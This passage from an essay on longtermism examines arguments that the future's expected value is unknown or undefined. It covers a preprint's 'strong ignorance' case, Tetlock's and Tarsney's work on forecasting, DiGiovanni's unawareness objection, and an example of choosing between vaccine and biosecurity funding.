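The preprint shows how much this matters using a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems worldwide, which would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe this century by 1%. The original estimate assumed that extinction would take away 10<sup>16</sup> years of life, all of them good. Under strong ignorance, only people alive now count. Eight billion people with 50 years left each have 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> years between them, so the benefit of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 25,000.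 On all but one of the six estimates considered, the money would then do more good in the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100.

Even slight evidence that the future will be good reverses this result. In the preprint's calculation, preventing extinction beats the charities on most of the estimates if the chance that the future is good is 50.1%. This is plausible because good futures in the preprint's model contain on average about half the maximum 10<sup>16</sup> years of net good life, and bad futures contain equally many years of net bad life. A 50.1% chance of good and a 49.9% chance of bad gives an expected 0.002 × 0.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>13</sup> years of net good life, which is 25 times the figure for people alive now. If the future population were much smaller, the chance of a good future would have to be much higher than 50.1%.

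Strong ignorance is easy to undermine. The preprint defends it by claiming that every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia, but anyone who accepts even a little of the argument from intention will deny this.

#### How far ahead we can see

The preprint also relies on the poor record of forecasters. Philip Tetlock studied experts' political and economic predictions for 20 years and found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. Demographers warn against relying on population forecasts beyond about 30 years. It would be surprising if we could forecast more reliably over a million years.

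Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, takes this evidence seriously but points out that the accuracy of Tetlock's experts declined towards chance over five years and was still significantly better than chance at the end. Tarsney also explains why someone might influence the distant future without being able to forecast it in detail. An action can have a lasting effect if it puts the world into a state that tends to persist, when it would otherwise have been in another such state. Extinction is an obvious example, because we can predict that humanity would stay extinct without knowing who would otherwise be in power in a thousand years.

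That helps predict whether there will be people, but not whether their lives will be good. Tarsney tests the case for influencing the distant future, assuming that more welfare is better and that we should maximise its expected total. He finds it strong for someone willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those probabilities. Someone reluctant to act on a one-in-a-billion chance may therefore set the distant future aside even if its expected value is positive.

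#### What nobody has thought of

A deeper objection to putting the odds at 50–50 is that even odds are themselves a precise claim. Someone who has never seen a coin may give it the same 50% chance of landing heads as someone who knows it is fair, but without a good reason.

Anthony DiGiovanni's later work on unawareness develops this objection. We are unaware of many possible outcomes of our actions and have only a vague idea of many others. He argues that this leaves us with no good reason to settle on one exact expected value, and that whether an action does more good than harm overall can be indeterminate. History gives this worry some support. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people who tried to estimate the value of the future long ago might not have considered whether animals matter, or known that there was a universe to settle, and we are probably missing something just as important.

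Someone persuaded by this might say only that the chance of a good future is between 49% and 52%. In the preprint's model, the expected value of the future could then be anywhere from −10<sup>14</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> years of life, and no figure in that range is more justified than another.

One reply is that we always have to act, and any action implies some odds. A doctor who treats a patient without knowing the diagnosis is in effect betting on one. But making that bet doesn't show that the doctor had good grounds for it. DiGiovanni objects to claiming that the choice is *better in expectation*, and people can choose without claiming that.

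### Zero, unknown and undefined

"We can't say that the future is good" might therefore mean that its expected value is zero, unknown or undefined, and the differences matter when deciding how to spend money.

Suppose an official can fund only one of two programmes. A vaccine would save 20,000 people and have no effect on the distant future. A biosecurity programme would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, saving an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Assume that the universe without us would be worth zero and that the worlds the programme saves are typical.

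| Value given survival | Which programme is better? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The vaccine | Evidence that good futures are more likely or better than bad ones are bad |
| Unknown, with a range that includes large positive and negative values | Neither, and they aren't equally good | Evidence that narrows the range |
| Undefined | Expected value gives no answer | A different rule for comparing gambles |

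If value given survival is zero, the distant future doesn't affect this choice, which then depends on the 12,000 extra lives. The official could still do a lot of good by improving the future. If surviving futures are equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, making survival more likely adds nothing to expected value, but moving one percentage point of probability from the bad outcome to the good one adds 2. *Axiological Cluelessness* concludes that efforts to prevent astronomical amounts of suffering would remain important in this case, though they may be harder to carry out than ordinary efforts to prevent extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise argues that altruists should try to influence the values and institutions that might be locked in, as well as reduce existential risk.

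If value given survival is unknown, the vaccine's extra lives may not settle which option is better. Suppose the official knows only that this value lies between −10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>13</sup> lives. The biosecurity programme's effect on the distant future is then worth anything from minus ten million lives to ten million. With a range that wide, a lead of 12,000 is far too small to make the vaccine better overall. The official could pay for research to try to narrow the range, though research can't be relied on to reveal everything nobody has thought of. She could also choose the vaccine for reasons that don't depend on total expected value, such as a duty to the people she serves, but she couldn't claim that it had the higher expected value.

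If expected value given survival is undefined, the official can't calculate it even if she knows every probability. She has to choose another way of comparing gambles, and that choice may determine which programme she funds before she looks at any evidence about vaccines. If she sets upper and lower limits on value, the expected value is defined and she can compare the programmes as usual. If she uses Wilkinson's method and the future tilts towards good, she should fund biosecurity, even if the vaccine would save everyone on Earth from some other disease that could never have caused extinction.
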